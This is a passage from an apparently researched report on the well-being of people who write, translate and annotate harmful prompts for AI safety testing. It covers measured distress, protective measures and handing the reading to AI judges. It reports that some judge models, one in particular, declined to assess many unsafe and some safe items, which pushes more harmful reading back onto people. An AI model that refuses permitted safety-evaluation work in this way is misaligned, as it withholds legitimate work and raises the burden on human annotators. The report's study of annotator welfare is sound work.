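| Negative emotions | Rose | 1.00 |
| Awareness of being stereotyped | Rose | 0.71 |
| Esteem for one's group | Fell | 0.47 |
| Personal self-esteem | No significant change | – |
| Positive emotions | No significant change | – |

Here *d* is the average change divided by the standard deviation of the changes. If the changes follow a normal distribution, a *d* of 1.08 means that about 86% of people felt more distressed afterwards. Participants averaged only about four attacks each, but five of the 20 reacted strongly enough that the researchers recommended follow-up support. Reactions included a pounding heart, shame and a feeling that personal achievement was out of reach.

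Most participants still wanted to continue. Fourteen said 45 minutes was too short, and Kim and colleagues report that the work gave participants a sense of agency because they saw themselves as protecting others from biased AI. Distress and a sense of purpose can evidently occur together, so annotators' willingness to continue is not good evidence that the work is harmless.

The study had no control group, so some of the distress may have come from doing an unfamiliar and demanding task while researchers watched. Participants answered the second round of questionnaires straight after the task, so their answers can't show how long the effects last, although no participant later reported sustained distress. The choice of participants could bias the result in either direction, because applicants had to describe bad experiences with the stereotype, but the researchers excluded seven whose answers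 suggested a risk of renewed trauma.

Localised and native prompts insult a group that the writer or annotator belongs to more often than generic translated prompts do. An Ethiopian annotator who checks a prompt about local ethnic tensions may belong to the group it insults, which is not a risk with a translated request for help hot-wiring a car. The prompts that add most to a test's local coverage may therefore be the most painful to write and check.

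### Safeguards and the evidence for them

Teams use many safeguards, but none of these studies compared people who had a particular safeguard with people who did not.

Warnings are the cheapest protection. Several AURA interviewees had expected an easy job and wanted clearer notice of what they would see and how it might affect them. However, one Sparrow rater pointed out that even being asked to consider a task could be upsetting. Kim and colleagues screened applicants with a questionnaire about trauma. Screening protects people at high risk but shrinks the pool of annotators, which may be a serious problem in a language with only three available.

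A right to skip prompts works best when people can use it before reading them. A translation team could label each prompt by topic and let editors choose topics in advance, so that someone who wants to avoid prompts about sexual violence never opens them. However, Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024) point out in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, an essay that draws on the history of content moderation, that people who red-team for their own employer may not be able to refuse.

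How people are paid can also affect how much harmful text they read. Welbl and colleagues paid annotators for time worked rather than per task, and in 2022 Anthropic chose to pay for time rather than use quotas. An editor paid per prompt loses money by taking a break or skipping an upsetting item. Hourly pay removes that penalty but rewards long days. Many AURA participants felt pressure to work long hours because employers measured their productivity by time or volume, and they would have preferred measures that also considered the severity of the content.

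A cap on the amount of work directly limits exposure to harmful text. The HarmPot project limited annotators to 200 texts a week. At that rate, one editor would need a week and a half for 300 prompts, and an AfriGuard annotator would need ten weeks to label 2,000. The link between hours and poor sleep in AURA supports some limit, but not 200 in particular. A weekly cap would not have prevented the distress in the Korean study, which appeared within 45 minutes.

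Teams can also mix harmful texts with harmless ones. Under the 30% limit on harmful texts that Welbl and colleagues used, 300 harmful prompts would need 700 harmless ones. Sets such as MultiJail far exceed this limit. Adding one benign control for every harmful prompt lowers the harmful share to 50% but doubles the number of prompts to translate.

Everyone in the AURA survey had access to professional support such as therapy, and 48 of the 67 had used it. They rated its usefulness 3.9 out of 5, slightly below disconnecting from work (4.1). One interviewee considered the sessions a waste because the therapist would not discuss problems from outside work. Another valued group therapy because colleagues described the same experiences. Only five of the nine red-teamers had used professional support, which Zhang and colleagues attribute partly to the role being new.

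Nearly all of these respondents were full-time employees or full-time contractors. A freelance translator hired online for 25 hours of editing is much less likely to have an employer who pays for therapy. Gillespie and colleagues warn that labour protections become harder to enforce when companies split such work into small pieces for contractors around the world. For AfriGuard, Azime and colleagues gave annotators safety training, extra time, optional breaks and access to support channels, and paid them above the average daily wage in each country. A freelancer's client could provide all of these, though the list alone doesn't show how well they worked.

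Some common protective tools don't suit translation. Moderators can blur a photograph, mute a video or view it in black and white, but translators have to read the words. Kim and colleagues offered a guided breathing exercise that would suit translators, but participants did it after the second round of questionnaires, so its effect is unknown.

Some Sparrow raters worried about what they had typed, and one wrote, "I do feel bad for some of the negative things I said". The researchers then added a statement to the instructions saying they understood that the conversations might not reflect a rater's beliefs. People who write harmful prompts in their native language could reasonably expect the same inexpensive written assurance.

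A translation team could produce better evidence at little cost by randomly assigning editors to batches with or without benign prompts mixed in and asking the same well-being question after every batch. If the team reported the share of negative answers and the share of editors who ever gave one, others could compare its results with both DeepMind studies.

### Handing the reading to machines

Azime and colleagues had Grok 3 generate the AfriGuard prompts, partly to reduce annotators' direct and repeated exposure to harmful content. This spared people from writing roughly 1,000 harmful requests per language, but three annotators still read each one.

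Models can also do some of the reading instead of people, if they don't refuse to process the material. The models considered as judges for AfriGuard differed greatly in how often they failed to return a judgement, and Claude Fable 5 failed even on some safe prompts.

| Judge | Unsafe, English | Unsafe, African languages | Safe, English | Safe, African languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 62.85% | 70.83% | 3.43% | 10.81% |
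| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 5.16% | 36.27% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0% | 0% |

The researchers retried each blocked judgement up to three times, so temporary technical errors are unlikely to explain the high rates. They stopped the Claude test early to save money, so its figures come from fewer prompts. For GPT-5.6 Sol, each column covers 928 unsafe prompts, so 0.11% is a single failure.

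When an AI judge declines to assess harmful material, people have to read it instead. If a team sent Claude Fable 5 the responses to 1,000 unsafe and 1,000 safe prompts in African languages, and had people judge whatever it declined, those people would receive 708 unsafe items and 108 safe ones at the rates in the table. Their total reading would fall by 59%, but the harmful share would rise from 50% to 87%, undoing the benefit of mixing in harmless prompts. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge, they would receive about one item.

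A model with a low rejection rate is usable but not necessarily accurate, so people still have to check some of its labels. If they read a random 100 of the 2,000 items, about 50 would involve harmful requests, while each AfriGuard annotator read 1,000 such items.

A model that agrees to judge responses may still decline to check translations, or may soften them. A team can test this by giving the model a few dozen translations whose errors a native speaker has already identified, including some that soften the original prompt, and counting how many it declines and how many errors it misses. The speaker has to read those few dozen, but the test indicates how much of the remaining reading the model could take over.
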